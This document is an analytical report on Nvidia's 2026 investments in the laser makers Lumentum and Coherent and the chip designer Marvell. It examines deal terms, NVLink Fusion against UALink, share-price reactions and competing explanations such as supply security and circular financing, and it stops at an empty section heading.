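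Where the companies' products overlap, a second supplier gives Nvidia a fallback if one factory has problems and some bargaining power over prices. Coherent's deal seems to have widened this overlap. Coherent said the deal gave Nvidia access to five more of its product families related to co-packaged optics, but did not name them.

Both companies also make optical circuit switches, which steer beams of light from one fibre to another without turning them into electrical signals. Lumentum's switches use tiny moving mirrors, and Coherent's use liquid crystals. The switches take tens of milliseconds to change a route, which is much too slow to direct individual packets of data, but they save power on connections that stay the same for a while. Lumentum claims, according to NAND Research, that they can cut network power use by 65% in a cluster of 100,000 AI chips. Nvidia did not mention either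 company's circuit switches in its announcements, so it is unclear whether the agreements cover them.

As a further hedge, Nvidia took part in a $500 million funding round for Ayar Labs at about the same time, as did its competitor AMD. Ayar Labs is a startup that makes small optical chips to sit beside processors. Its technology could become useful if optical links move into the rack, but it doesn't replace the laser factories that Nvidia needed for its existing switches.

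### Why Nvidia did not buy one of them

In 2020 Nvidia acquired Mellanox, an Israeli maker of switches and network adapters, for $6.9 billion. Mellanox had bought two optical technology companies in 2013, but according to NAND Research it cut back its transceiver development in 2017 during a dispute with the activist investor Starboard Value. It then bought lasers and other optical parts from outside suppliers, including Lumentum and a company that later became part of Coherent, and Nvidia inherited its dependence on them.

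NAND Research names price as the first obstacle to buying a laser maker outright. Lumentum's market value was about $50 billion, nearly 24 times its annual revenue, and Coherent's was $48.5 billion, almost 8 times its revenue. Nvidia would also have had to pay a premium. But either company's market value was about half the cash that Nvidia's operations generated in fiscal 2026, so Nvidia could have afforded one.

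Nvidia's immediate purpose was to fund a factory, and the $2 billion it paid for new shares went to Lumentum itself. If Nvidia had bought the company for $50 billion, the money would have gone to Lumentum's shareholders, and Nvidia would still have had to find the money for a factory.

Regulators were a more serious obstacle. Both companies sell to telecommunications firms and to cloud companies that design their own AI chips, and NAND Research expected authorities in the United States, Europe and China to resist Nvidia's control of such a supplier. Nvidia had already abandoned a $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after regulators objected. A review lasting a year or more would have delayed any plans that depended on the merger, while the March investments closed in a day.

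Two customers accounted for 38% of Lumentum's revenue in the March quarter. Cloud companies that compete with Nvidia in AI chips might not want to depend on a supplier Nvidia owns, or to tell that supplier about their future designs. If they left, Lumentum would lose sales that help pay for its factories. Coherent would also have reason to favour Nvidia's competitors, and Nvidia could end up with one secure supplier and one less willing than before.

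Nvidia's stake of about 4% in each company gave it little say in how they were run, so it could secure parts only through its purchase contracts. It also could not prevent either supplier from being acquired, as Marvell's later agreement to buy Lumentum showed.

### Share prices in March

Before Nvidia invested, Lumentum's market value had risen about tenfold in a year and Coherent's about fourfold, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Nvidia Invests US$4 Billion in Photonic Technology*.

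Coherent's shares closed 15.4% higher on 2 March, according to *Coherent Stock Pulls Back After 15% Surge On Multibillion Nvidia AI Deal* (Singh, 2026). The gain took the price from $258.93 to $298.91 and made Nvidia's new shares worth $2.33 billion. Lumentum's shares rose more than 10% during the day. The broad market can't account for gains this large. Even if the S&P 500 had risen 2.9%, as it did on an unusually strong day at the end of the month, Coherent would have outperformed the index by 12.5 percentage points and Lumentum by more than 7.

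Coherent's existing shares gained $7.5 billion in value. As with Marvell, Nvidia's cash alone does not explain the gain. Investors may have expected large profits from the orders, or taken Nvidia's choice as evidence that demand for optical parts would last.

Rallies' *Lumentum Shares Drop 11% on Optics Profit-Taking After NVIDIA-Fueled Surge* reports that Lumentum fell 11% on 3 March and attributes the fall to investors taking profits. The article wrongly states that all $4 billion went to Coherent, so its account calls for some caution. If the 11% figure is right, Lumentum lost most or all of its gain from the deal, since a fall of that size cancels a rise of about 12%. Share prices fell widely that day, which probably explains part of the drop.

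Coherent also fell before trading opened on 3 March. By about 10 March its shares were at $264.88, according to Finviz's *Why Coherent (COHR) Stock Is Trading Up Today*. They were still 2.3% above their price before the deal, but had lost about 85% of the first day's gain.

After the first week, other news makes the effect of Nvidia's investment hard to isolate. On 6 March, S&P Dow Jones Indices announced that Lumentum would join the S&P 500 on 23 March. Funds that copy the index must buy the shares of a new member. GMT8 Press' *Partial optical communications shares move against the market trend* (2026) reports that Lumentum rose about 11% on 9 March while the wider market fell. Coherent was also due to join the index on 23 March, and StockStory's *Why Coherent (COHR) Stock Is Trading Up Today* (2026) links a 4.8% rise in its shares to that news. Coherent gained another 6.9% on 18 March,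 after it presented new products at an optics conference and an analyst raised a price target.

These gains didn't last either. HoldingsIntel's *Position history for NVIDIA CORP's holdings in COHERENT CORP* values Nvidia's stake in Coherent at $1.9 billion at the end of March, about 5% less than Nvidia paid four weeks earlier.

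## The Marvell investment of 31 March 2026

Marvell sold Nvidia the same kind of share that Lumentum had sold it four weeks earlier, also for $2 billion. Marvell and Nvidia agreed to connect the AI chips that Marvell designs for cloud companies to Nvidia's systems, even though cloud companies order many of those chips as substitutes for Nvidia's GPUs. Unlike in the Lumentum deal, Nvidia announced no orders, and Marvell had no laser factory to build.

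### The price and size of the stake

Nvidia bought 2,000,000 convertible preferred shares for $1,000 each. Each one converts into 10.8890 common shares under Marvell's *Certificate of Designation of Preferences, Rights and Limitations* (2026), the legal document that created the preferred shares. The whole stake converts into at most 21,778,000 common shares, at a price Marvell gives as about $91.8355 each. As at Lumentum, a stock split or an unpublished clause of the purchase agreement could change these numbers.

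The conversion price was 4.6% above Marvell's close of about $87.80 on 30 March, the day before the investment, whereas Nvidia had bought its Intel and Coherent shares at a discount. But Horner (2026), in *Chip Stock Surges on $2 Billion Nvidia AI Partnership*, reports that Marvell's shares fell 7.5% on 30 March, which puts the previous close, on Friday 27 March, at about $94.90. The conversion price lies between the two closes, so the companies may have used an average of several days' prices, though they did not explain their method.

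At the end of April, Marvell had 875,553,173 common shares. If Nvidia converted its whole investment into common shares, the total would be 897,331,173, and Nvidia would own 2.4% of them. Nvidia's stakes in Lumentum and Coherent were larger, at about 4% each, because those companies were worth less than Marvell. Marvell also issued 26.6 million shares for two acquisitions in February, which diluted its existing shareholders slightly more than Nvidia's investment would.

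### What Nvidia can and cannot influence

Each preferred share carries as many votes as the common shares it converts into. Nvidia can use its 21.8 million votes on executives' pay, the choice of auditor, other shareholders' proposals and any merger that needs shareholders' approval. It can't vote on electing or removing directors, which is a major limit because directors appoint the chief executive and approve the company's strategy. Nvidia could gain this vote by converting its shares, but it would still have only 2.4% of the votes.

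The results of Marvell's annual meeting on 25 June give an idea of how little that is. The closest vote, an advisory one on executives' pay, passed by 327.6 million to 258.6 million. Another 21.8 million votes against would have cut the margin from 69 million to 47 million.

Nvidia may not have voted. Marvell reported a total of 710,472,745 shares in the elections of directors and the same total for every other proposal. Nvidia's preferred shares have no vote in the elections of directors but do have one on the other proposals, so if Nvidia had voted, the total for those proposals should have been 21.8 million higher.

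Nvidia can veto only changes to the terms of the preferred shares that would disadvantage it. The published terms give it no veto over Marvell's products, customers or acquisitions, and no seat on the board. The eight people Marvell nominated as directors in May were all existing directors. Nvidia also has no pre-emptive right, which would have let it buy part of any new share issue to maintain its percentage stake.

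Nvidia also receives little in dividends. Marvell pays 6 cents a share each quarter, which gives Nvidia about $1.3 million a quarter, or roughly 0.25% a year on its $2 billion. Almost all of Nvidia's profit or loss on the investment will come from changes in Marvell's share price.

The shares give Nvidia very little control over Marvell. Nvidia probably has more influence through NVLink, since Marvell needs Nvidia's permission to build chips that use it.

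### How a custom accelerator joins an Nvidia rack

NVLink used to connect only Nvidia's own processors. In May 2025 Nvidia announced NVLink Fusion, which opens it to chips from other companies. The main component is a chiplet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $2B in Marvell as part of new interconnect partnership* (2026). A chiplet is a small chip that a designer can package with other chips so that they work as one processor.

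Suppose a cloud company wants a custom accelerator (XPU) for the AI models it runs most often. Its engineers and Marvell decide which calculations the chip should do quickly, and Marvell helps turn those choices into a detailed design. The package also contains the NVLink chiplet. The accelerator sends its results over a very short connection inside the package to the chiplet, which sends them out as an NVLink signal. The signal then goes through an NVLink switch to another accelerator or a GPU, as a signal from one of Nvidia's own chips would.

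This saves the cloud company the difficult work of developing its own fast network. A slow connection would leave the accelerators idle while they wait for each other's results. According to Tom's Hardware's *Why Nvidia just poured $2 billion into AI ASIC competitor Marvell* (2026), NVLink connects up to 72 accelerators in a rack and carries up to 1.8 terabytes a second for each GPU. That is about fourteen times the bandwidth of PCIe 5.0, a common standard for attaching accelerators to servers.

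The joint announcement by Nvidia and Marvell divides the work as follows.

| Part | What it does | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Custom accelerators (XPUs) | AI calculations | Marvell |
| Scale-up networking compatible with NVLink Fusion | Connections within the rack | Marvell |
| NVLink interconnect | Connections within the rack | Nvidia |
| Vera CPUs | General computing, and preparing work for the accelerators | Nvidia |
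| ConnectX network adapters | Connecting processors to the wider network | Nvidia |
| BlueField data processing units | Storage, security and network tasks | Nvidia |
| Spectrum-X switches | Ethernet connections between racks | Nvidia |

It isn't clear from this how the two companies will share the work on connections within the rack. Marvell might design switch chips that work with NVLink, or only the chips and optical parts that carry NVLink signals over longer distances. The companies named no product, customer or delivery date.

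Each NVLink Fusion system must include at least one Nvidia product, such as a CPU, a GPU or a switch. Nvidia also decides which companies receive a licence.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rack costs $3 million, including $2 million for the accelerators. A cloud company that buys a complete Nvidia rack pays Nvidia the full $3 million. If it uses Marvell's accelerators and buys everything else from Nvidia, Nvidia still receives $1 million. If it builds the rack around a competing connection system, Nvidia may receive nothing. Nvidia would much prefer to sell the GPUs, but once a customer has decided on its own accelerator, NVLink Fusion lets Nvidia keep part of the sale, whether or not lock-in was the aim of the investment.

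The deal gives Marvell access to customers who want their own accelerators but already use Nvidia's equipment, or want to combine the two. Marvell already had some of this access because, as IEEE ComSoc points out, it was part of NVLink Fusion before the deal, as were MediaTek and Alchip, which also design custom chips. Some of Marvell's investors had feared losing much of Marvell's Amazon work to Alchip, and expected that to happen. Nvidia did not invest $2 billion in either competitor or make a similar joint announcement with them, which could help Marvell when it bids for new designs. But the deal as announced is not exclusive, and Nvidia can go on licensing NVLink to both.

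### Cash without promised orders

On 2 March Nvidia had given both laser makers multibillion-dollar purchase commitments, but Marvell appears not to have received one. Neither the joint announcement nor Marvell's notice of the share sale includes an order, minimum volume or capacity right, and the revenue notes in Marvell's next quarterly report don't list a purchase commitment. The unpublished purchase agreement could in theory contain a promise of orders, but Marvell would have had good reason to announce orders on that scale.

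The absence of a purchase commitment makes sense given what Marvell is supposed to sell. Nvidia buys lasers for its own switches, so it can promise to buy more of them. Cloud companies buy custom accelerators, and Nvidia can't place orders on their behalf. It can only make Marvell's chips easier to use with the rest of a data centre. If no large customer chooses an accelerator with NVLink Fusion, this part of the partnership will bring Marvell no revenue.

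Marvell also had less need for the money to fund a particular project. It spent only $156 million on property and equipment in the quarter to 2 May. It reported that its cash rose from $2.64 billion to $3.84 billion over the quarter. It paid $1.27 billion for its two acquisitions, net of the cash acquired, and spent $200 million on share buybacks. It also borrowed almost $1 billion and repaid $500 million of older debt.

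Without Nvidia's investment, Marvell would have finished the quarter with about $1.84 billion in cash, all else being equal. That is less than it had in January but not a crisis, and lenders were willing to provide more. The $2 billion gave Marvell more room for acquisitions and research. Marvell did not need the money to pay for capacity, whereas Lumentum arguably did.

### Silicon photonics and mobile networks

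The companies also agreed to work together on optical connections and silicon photonics, which uses silicon chips to guide and control light. They did not announce a product or a budget.

Marvell already had much of the technology. Its co-packaged optics combine hundreds of components in a single device. Its purchase of Celestial AI in February added a chiplet called Photonic Fabric, which can sit beside a processor and send data as light within a rack or between racks. The $3.5 billion price includes an estimate of what Marvell will owe the sellers if Celestial reaches certain revenue targets. SiliconANGLE puts the maximum price at $5.5 billion.

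This matters for NVLink because copper limits its reach. A group of processors that has outgrown one rack needs connections several metres long at the same speed, which Photonic Fabric is designed to provide. Marvell expects large-scale use to start in 2027. In March Murphy forecast that Celestial's products would reach annualized revenue of $500 million in the quarter ending in January 2028 and $1 billion a year later, MarketBeat reports. Sales could go well beyond that if Nvidia adopted the products for its own racks, but the announcement doesn't commit it to doing so. Nvidia also has its own silicon photonics designs, which Marvell could end up competing with.

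Marvell's list of the components inside the Photonic Fabric chiplet does not include a laser, so the chiplet needs an external light source, as Nvidia's co-packaged switches do. Marvell therefore supplies a different part of an optical link than Lumentum and Coherent do, and greater use of its products would increase demand for lasers.

The last part of the partnership concerns mobile networks. Nvidia sells Aerial, a set of hardware and software that runs 5G networks on Nvidia processors. AI-RAN is the idea that the same equipment could handle both phone signals and AI tasks. Marvell sells the signal processors used in many conventional base stations, which exchange radio signals with phones.

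Here, too, Nvidia's plans threaten Marvell's existing business. Nokia has a contract with Marvell for custom chips that runs until the mid-2030s, according to IEEE ComSoc, but since Nvidia invested in Nokia, Nokia's executives have talked about moving to general-purpose hardware. If GPUs take over the most demanding signal processing, Nokia will need fewer of Marvell's chips. Samsung also uses Marvell's chips in its traditional base stations, and one of its executives expects software on standard processors to replace such equipment eventually. Working with Nvidia might get Marvell's chips into the newer networks. The companies did not specify which Marvell chips they would use, and this market is for now much smaller than the data-centre market.

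### Marvell's work for Nvidia's competitors

Amazon Web Services is Marvell's largest customer for custom chips. Marvell helps it develop Trainium, a series of AI accelerators that Amazon uses in place of some GPUs. Marvell also works on Microsoft's Maia accelerator. Tom's Hardware reports that Marvell is understood to have worked with Google on Axion, a CPU for cloud computing. Axion does the kind of work that Nvidia would like its own CPUs to do, though it does not replace GPUs.

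Nvidia's gross margin is 71%, so a customer that buys hundreds of thousands of accelerators can save a great deal by paying a designer and a manufacturer directly for its own chip. The chip can also leave out features the customer doesn't need. But the customer has to pay for the design before it knows how well the chip will work, and has to write or adapt software for it.

The market for custom AI chips is growing quickly, but Marvell may lose share. In January, Counterpoint Research, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimated that shipments of custom AI chips for servers would triple between 2024 and 2027. It expected Marvell's shipments only to double, which would reduce its share by a third, while Broadcom kept about 60% of the design business. Murphy was more optimistic, saying in March that Marvell had won a record number of new designs in fiscal 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Both may be right,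 because a forecast of shipments to 2027 could easily leave out designs that go into production later.

Nvidia's stake in Marvell is far too small to offset the sales it would lose if cloud companies replaced its GPUs with Marvell's chips. Marvell's shares should rise in that case, but even if the company's value doubled, Nvidia would gain only $2 billion, about four days of its data centre revenue in fiscal 2026. Nvidia could earn much more by selling CPUs, switches and adapters to go with Marvell's accelerators.

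Marvell also helps develop UALink, the open alternative to NVLink that AMD and Broadcom support. Marvell told shareholders in March that it was "committed" to developing switches for it. It said it bought XConn, for $469 million, partly to strengthen its UALink switch team. It repeated this in its quarterly report at the end of May, two months after Nvidia invested. It has told investors that it plans to give customers samples of a UALink switch with a capacity of 115 terabits a second, more than twice that of the 51.2-terabit Ethernet switches it describes in its annual report.

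Nothing in the published terms prevents Marvell from supporting both systems. Nvidia can't choose Marvell's directors, and shareholders don't vote on product plans. Marvell has good commercial reasons to support both, because its cloud customers haven't all chosen the same one. If it gave up UALink, it might lose customers who chose custom chips to depend less on Nvidia. Marvell is also developing switches for a third option, Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN), which adapts ordinary data centre networking for use between accelerators.

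By the end of March, Nvidia had invested in at least three backers of UALink, a standard meant to compete with Nvidia's own: Marvell, Intel and Synopsys.

### NVLink Fusion and UALink compared

| | NVLink Fusion | UALink |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Nvidia | A consortium that does not include Nvidia |
| Nvidia products required | At least one in each system | None |
| Companies involved | Marvell, Arm, Samsung Foundry, Qualcomm, Fujitsu, MediaTek, Alchip and others | AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Marvell and others |
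| Accelerators in one group | 72 in the racks Nvidia sells | Up to 1,024 in the 1.0 specification |
| Readiness in spring 2026 | NVLink in wide use with Nvidia's GPUs | No production hardware yet |

UALink is more open than NVLink Fusion. In principle, a customer could buy accelerators from one company and switches from another, then change either supplier for the next generation. Competition between the suppliers should keep prices down. With NVLink Fusion, the customer can choose who designs the accelerator or CPU, but the designer must be licensed by Nvidia and the system must contain something from Nvidia. IEEE ComSoc argues that a customer who builds only on NVLink gives Nvidia great bargaining power. A customer might accept an attractive price for the first rack but have few alternatives when it orders the next thousand.

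NVLink Fusion had many partners by the time of the Marvell deal, but that did not mean customers had many products to choose from. Samsung's chip manufacturing business joined in October 2025 and offers to help customers design and produce compatible chips. Arm, which licenses processor designs to many other companies, joined in November, and SiFive, which licenses designs based on the free RISC-V standard, joined in January 2026. Broadcom, which designs Google's TPU accelerators and works with Meta, had not joined, so a large part of the custom chip market remained outside Nvidia's programme.

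The difference in group size makes UALink's advantage look larger than it is, because 1,024 accelerators is the maximum its specification allows, while 72 is the number Nvidia had installed for customers. Builders of a very large UALink group would still have to solve the problems of power, cooling and cable length that limit NVLink racks. Speeds are also hard to compare. The UALink 1.0 specification provides for 200 billion transfers a second on each lane, but an accelerator's total speed depends on how many links it has and how many lanes are in each.

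NVLink was clearly ahead of UALink in readiness. Customers had been running it for years, and a buyer in spring 2026 could order a working rack. UALink's supporters still had to produce switches, test them with accelerators from different companies and fix any problems. NVLink's lead was smaller for custom accelerators than for GPUs, because a new accelerator with an NVLink chiplet usually takes years to design, manufacture and test. A cloud company starting a design in 2026 was therefore choosing a connection system for around 2028, by which time UALink could well have caught up.

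This helps explain the timing of Nvidia's investment. Cloud companies choose a connection system early in a chip's design and can't easily change it later. If Marvell can offer them a tested NVLink design while its UALink switches are still at the sample stage, more of them are likely to choose NVLink for the next generation.

### Share prices on 31 March

Marvell's shares closed at $99.05, up 12.8%, according to AllMind AI's *Stock Market Today, March 31*. That gain is consistent with Horner's report from that morning. Horner had the shares up 9.7% at $96.30 at 10:25, which implies a previous close of about $87.78. Investors traded 50.9 million shares, nearly three times the average of the previous three months.

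The whole stock market rose strongly that day. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 3/31/2026* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 had its largest gain since the previous May because investors hoped for an end to the war between the United States and Iran. Technology shares rose more than most. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) reports gains of 3.8% for the Nasdaq Composite and 6.2% for the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies.

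The table subtracts each index's change from Marvell's gain. The last column converts the result into dollars, using Marvell's 874 million common shares and its market value of about $76.7 billion the day before.

| Comparison | Index change | Marvell's market-adjusted return | Equivalent market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | | 12.8% (unadjusted) | $9.8 billion |
| S&P 500 | 2.9% | 9.9 points | $7.6 billion |
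| Nasdaq Composite | 3.8% | 9.0 points | $6.9 billion |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | 6.2% | 6.6 points | $5.1 billion |

The chip index is the best of these comparisons because Marvell's shares react to much the same news as those of other chip companies. Adjusting for it cuts the apparent effect of the deal almost in half. Malik (2026), in *MRVL, ON, SNDK Lead Chip Stock Rally*, gives a gain of only 3.1% for a fund that also tracks chip shares, which would make Marvell's adjusted return 9.7 points. That figure is hard to reconcile with the gains of 5% to 11% that the same article gives for Nvidia, Arm and ON Semiconductor, so the index's 6.2% gain is more believable.

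The timing of the rise points to a similar number. By 10:25, Marvell was up 9.7% and Nvidia 2.6%, a difference of 7.1 points. The major indexes doubled their gains after midday, when news came that Iran might accept a ceasefire, but the difference at the close was 7.2 points. So Marvell seems to have gained about 7 points from its own news early in the morning and then risen with other chip shares.

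Even this figure may be too high, because Marvell had fallen sharply on Monday 30 March. Its closing price of $99.05 on 31 March was only 4.4% above the close on Friday 27 March. The chip index had more than recovered its Monday losses, so Marvell's lead over it across the two days was less than 4.4 percentage points. If Monday's fall was a temporary scare, part of Tuesday's rise was a recovery that would have happened anyway. Fund managers adjusting their holdings at the end of the quarter may also have contributed to the rise.

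Subtracting the chip index reduces Marvell's gain in market value from about five times the $2 billion investment to about 2.5 times.

Nvidia received only a small part of the gain, because other shareholders owned nearly all of Marvell and Nvidia had paid more than the previous day's price. Its preferred shares convert into 21,778,000 common shares, which were worth $2.157 billion at the closing price, a paper gain of $157 million, or 7.9%. Nvidia's operations generated about that much cash every 13 hours in fiscal 2026. Marvell's other shareholders gained more than 60 times as much as Nvidia.

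Nvidia's shares rose 5.6%, slightly less than the chip index, so there is little sign that investors thought the deal made Nvidia more valuable.

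## How analysts explained the investments

In spring and summer 2026, analysts offered five main explanations for Nvidia's investments: it was securing scarce parts, drawing makers of custom accelerators into NVLink, hedging against rivals' chips, financing its own sales, or looking for a return on spare cash. Several of these can be true at once. Securing scarce parts is the best explanation of the deals with laser makers, but it doesn't explain the Marvell deal well.

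### Nvidia's own account

The companies said little in their announcements about why Nvidia was buying shares. In a joint announcement, Marvell and Nvidia promised customers "greater choice and flexibility" (Marvell 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and its chief executive at the time, gave a fuller account in April when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him (*Jensen Huang*). Huang said Nvidia was "prefetching the bottlenecks", meaning it looked for parts likely to run short and helped suppliers expand beforehand. He gave the investments in Lumentum and Coherent as an example. Nvidia had also developed new manufacturing and testing methods and licensed the patents to its suppliers.

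Huang's general rule was to do "as much as needed, as little as possible", so Nvidia should step in only where nobody else would. He also said Nvidia did not want to be in the financing business.

By this rule, the investment in Lumentum makes sense, because Lumentum had recently been left with idle factories and had reason to expand slowly. The investment in Marvell is harder to justify, because Marvell had no factory to build and could borrow easily. If Nvidia needed to invest in Marvell, it was probably for some reason other than Marvell's need for money.

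### Securing scarce parts

Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum gave this explanation the day after the laser deals, in *NVIDIA's $4B Optics Bet Signals Photonics as AI's Next Bottleneck* (Burke, 2026). He cites reports that demand for optical transceivers was twice the supply because so few companies can make indium phosphide lasers. He compares this to 2023–24, when a shortage of CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging a processor with its memory, held back production of Nvidia's H100 GPU. Nvidia responded to that shortage by paying for packaging capacity in advance, and it buys memory from three competing suppliers. In Burke's view, it was now doing the same for lasers.

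The terms of the laser deals support this reading. Nvidia got capacity rights from two suppliers and placed large orders with them, and its investment could help pay for new production lines. It received no such rights from Marvell.

The cost of a shortage also makes the explanation plausible. Nvidia's data centre revenue averaged $3.7 billion a week in fiscal 2026. If a missing part held up all those sales for one week, Nvidia, at its gross margin of 71%, would lose or have to wait for about $2.6 billion of gross profit, more than it paid for either stake. Even a modest chance of such a delay could justify paying for some capacity that later goes unused.

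The timing fits less well. Burke wrote that supply would keep up with Nvidia's Rubin systems only if the two companies could expand laser production within 18 to 24 months. Lumentum's Greensboro plant is due to ramp up in mid-2028, too late for that window. Until then, Nvidia has to rely on existing factories and any production lines the companies can add to them, so it partly secured a larger share of lasers that other customers also wanted.

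Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, seems to have described this situation at an investor conference on 18 May. According to Must Charts' *J.P. Morgan 54th TMT Conference · Fireside Chat* (2026), a set of notes in Korean, Nvidia had reserved indium phosphide capacity at both laser makers and held options on more. Amazon, Meta and others were offering to pay in advance or to sign "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a customer pays for an agreed amount even if it doesn't take delivery. Lumentum wanted to sign some of these deals within the next quarter, before Nvidia used its options. If the notes are accurate, Nvidia's formally nonexclusive agreements could still leave other buyers with little capacity.

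The length of the shortage is less clear. Huang told Patel that no bottleneck in chip production lasts more than two or three years once suppliers see the demand. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Nvidia keeps failing to expand its supply chain enough, even though Huang says it needs only a few years' notice. Burke expected shortages of memory and advanced packaging to end in 2028 or 2029 and thought optical parts could follow a similar course. If so, the Greensboro plant would open near the end of the shortage. Burke also warned that American factories would still depend on indium, whose supply is concentrated in China.

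### Keeping custom accelerators on Nvidia's connections

Most explanations of the Marvell deal pointed to cloud companies' growing use of custom accelerators. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s US$2B Marvell Deal*, Nvidia wanted these chips to keep using connections, switches and optical links that Nvidia defines. Jacob Bourne of the research firm EMarketer told Singh and Lamba of Reuters that the deal would help Nvidia remain "a key access point" as customers used more kinds of chips. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s $2 billion Marvell bet is not an investment* (2026) called the deal a toll booth.

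The argument depends on the assumption that cloud companies will order custom chips whatever Nvidia does. Marvell's order book supports this assumption. The Next Web counts 18 active projects, 12 for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta and six for newer AI customers. Burke (2026), in *Will NVIDIA Investment Accelerate Marvell’s XPU Growth?*, argues that this growing list pressured Nvidia to keep control of the connections between chips.

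Cloud companies must also be willing to buy some Nvidia equipment in exchange for a connection system that already works. The best evidence that they are willing comes from Amazon, Marvell's largest customer for custom chips. Burke reports that Amazon plans to use NVLink Fusion in Trainium4, a future version of its accelerator. Amazon could afford to develop an alternative, which makes its choice stronger evidence of NVLink's appeal.

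But the same example makes it less clear what the $2 billion bought. Burke described Amazon's plans two days after the investment. Companies plan such chips years ahead, so Amazon had almost certainly chosen NVLink Fusion before Nvidia owned any of Marvell. Amazon's plans therefore required a licence but no investment in Marvell. IEEE ComSoc suggests the stake gives Nvidia a further reason to promote Marvell's products to its customers. It does, but Nvidia would receive only 2.4% of any resulting gain in Marvell's value, while it keeps all the profit on its own equipment.

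Only NVLink Fusion systems must include an Nvidia product. Marvell is still developing switches for UALink and for Ethernet-based connections, so a customer could hire Marvell and buy nothing from Nvidia. The Next Web therefore overstates Nvidia's gain when it claims that every custom chip Marvell designs for the big cloud companies will now earn Nvidia money.

The deal may have affected Nvidia's competitors more. In *Beyond NVLink Fusion*, written for Counterpoint Research, Shah (2026) describes all three investments as partnerships with companies that also compete with Nvidia, and expects them to put strong pressure on AMD and Broadcom. Broadcom in particular now has to compete for custom chip projects with a rival that can offer a close link to Nvidia's systems.

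Huang played down the threat from custom chips. Within weeks of Nvidia's investment in Marvell, he told Patel that all the growth in Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium accelerators came from one customer, Anthropic. He also said that customers saved little with custom chips, because the companies that design them earn margins of about 65%, compared with Nvidia's 70%. On those figures, a chip that costs $30 to make sells for $100 at Nvidia's margin and about $86 at the designer's. That 14% difference would save billions of dollars for a company that spends tens of billions on chips. If Huang meant what he said, Nvidia invested in Marvell to protect itself against a threat he considered small.

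### Hedging against rivals' chips

The Next Web also argues that Nvidia's stakes give it financial exposure to potential competitors. AllMind's *Nvidia's partnership and investment in Marvell is such a big deal* mentions the same benefit. If customers replace GPUs with custom accelerators, Marvell's shares should rise and offset some of Nvidia's lost sales.

Nvidia's stake in Marvell is much too small to offset lost GPU sales. If cloud companies cancelled $10 billion of GPU orders and bought Marvell's accelerators instead, Nvidia would lose $7.1 billion of gross profit. Marvell's market value would have to rise by almost $300 billion for Nvidia's 2.4% stake to cover that loss. Nearly all of Nvidia's protection comes from the equipment it can still sell through NVLink Fusion, and it would have that protection without owning any Marvell shares.

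Lumentum and Coherent are a somewhat better hedge in one respect, because large clusters need lasers whoever makes the processors, and both companies can sell to Nvidia's rivals. But Nvidia owns only about 4% of each. None of the three stakes protects it from a general fall in AI spending, which would reduce both its sales and the value of these holdings. An analyst cited in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) calls this being "double exposed".

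### Circular financing

Criticism that Nvidia finances its own sales increased as its investments grew. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years*, reported in September that about half of those investments were in private companies and that many of the companies Nvidia had invested in bought its chips. The *Financial Times* columnist Rana Foroohar (2026), in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, likened Nvidia's financing to a Jenga tower. Critics argue that sales to companies paying with Nvidia's money may exaggerate the real demand for AI chips, and that a failure at one company could spread to the others.

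The table follows the money from a typical customer investment and from the three supplier investments.

| | CoreWeave | Lumentum and Coherent | Marvell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main business with Nvidia | Buys its systems | Sell it lasers and optical parts | Designs chips that can connect to its systems |
| Likely uses of the $2 billion | Data centres, staff and research | Factories, research and operations | Acquisitions and research |
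| Who pays Nvidia afterwards | CoreWeave | Buyers of systems that contain the parts | Cloud companies that use NVLink Fusion |
| Does the money support Nvidia's own sales? | Yes, at least indirectly | Not directly | Only if it helps Marvell win NVLink Fusion customers |

The charge fits CoreWeave fairly well. Huang came close to accepting its logic when he told Patel that he regretted not investing in Anthropic earlier and did not intend to repeat the mistake. Google and Amazon had invested, he said, and "in return" Anthropic used their computing power. He defended Nvidia's investments by saying that AI developers needed more money than venture capital firms would risk, and that CoreWeave and Nebius would not be where they are without Nvidia's support. In effect, he was arguing that the circle is worthwhile because it creates businesses that later support themselves. That doesn't refute the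 charge, and it will be true only if enough people pay to use the computers.

Lumentum and Coherent are Nvidia's suppliers, so money flows from Nvidia to them. Nvidia earns revenue from their parts only when a cloud company buys switches that contain them, so the two investments can't directly inflate Nvidia's revenue.

The laser makers still depend on circular financing between Nvidia and its customers. For example, if a cloud company uses money from Nvidia to buy a $100 million network from it, and the network contains $10 million of lasers, the laser maker's $10 million in sales depends on the same financing as Nvidia's $100 million. If Nvidia stopped supporting its customers, some laser orders would disappear too, even though the laser maker took no part in that financing.

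Nvidia's orders also create another, smaller loop, because they increase Lumentum's revenue, which can increase the value of Nvidia's shares in Lumentum. In early March, investors valued Lumentum at almost 24 times its annual revenue. If that ratio held, an extra $1 billion a year in orders would add about $24 billion to Lumentum's market value, and Nvidia's 3.9% of that would be worth more than $900 million. The effect would be smaller in practice, because the share price already reflected expectations of rapid growth. Looking at Nvidia's orders separately would still help an investor judge demand for Lumentum's lasers.

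Marvell is closer to a supplier than to a customer. Tom's Hardware contrasts the CoreWeave deal, which funds a buyer of GPUs, with the Marvell deal, which brings in the designer of an alternative to them. If Amazon buys Nvidia switches to go with accelerators from Marvell, it pays with its own money. Nvidia hopes the partnership will lead to sales, as most companies do with their partnerships. The charge that Nvidia is funding its own sales would be stronger if Marvell used the $2 billion to subsidise customers who chose NVLink Fusion, but nothing in the announced terms suggests that it will.

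Nvidia sounded more cautious by November. Uberti, Mollica and Galkina (2026) report in *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI’s Circular Economy* that Colette Kress, who had by then replaced Huang as interim chief executive, said Nvidia was proud of supporting the industry and would remain disciplined about new deals. She added that the company had a lot of work to do to understand whether these were the right kinds of investments.

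### What shares add to an order

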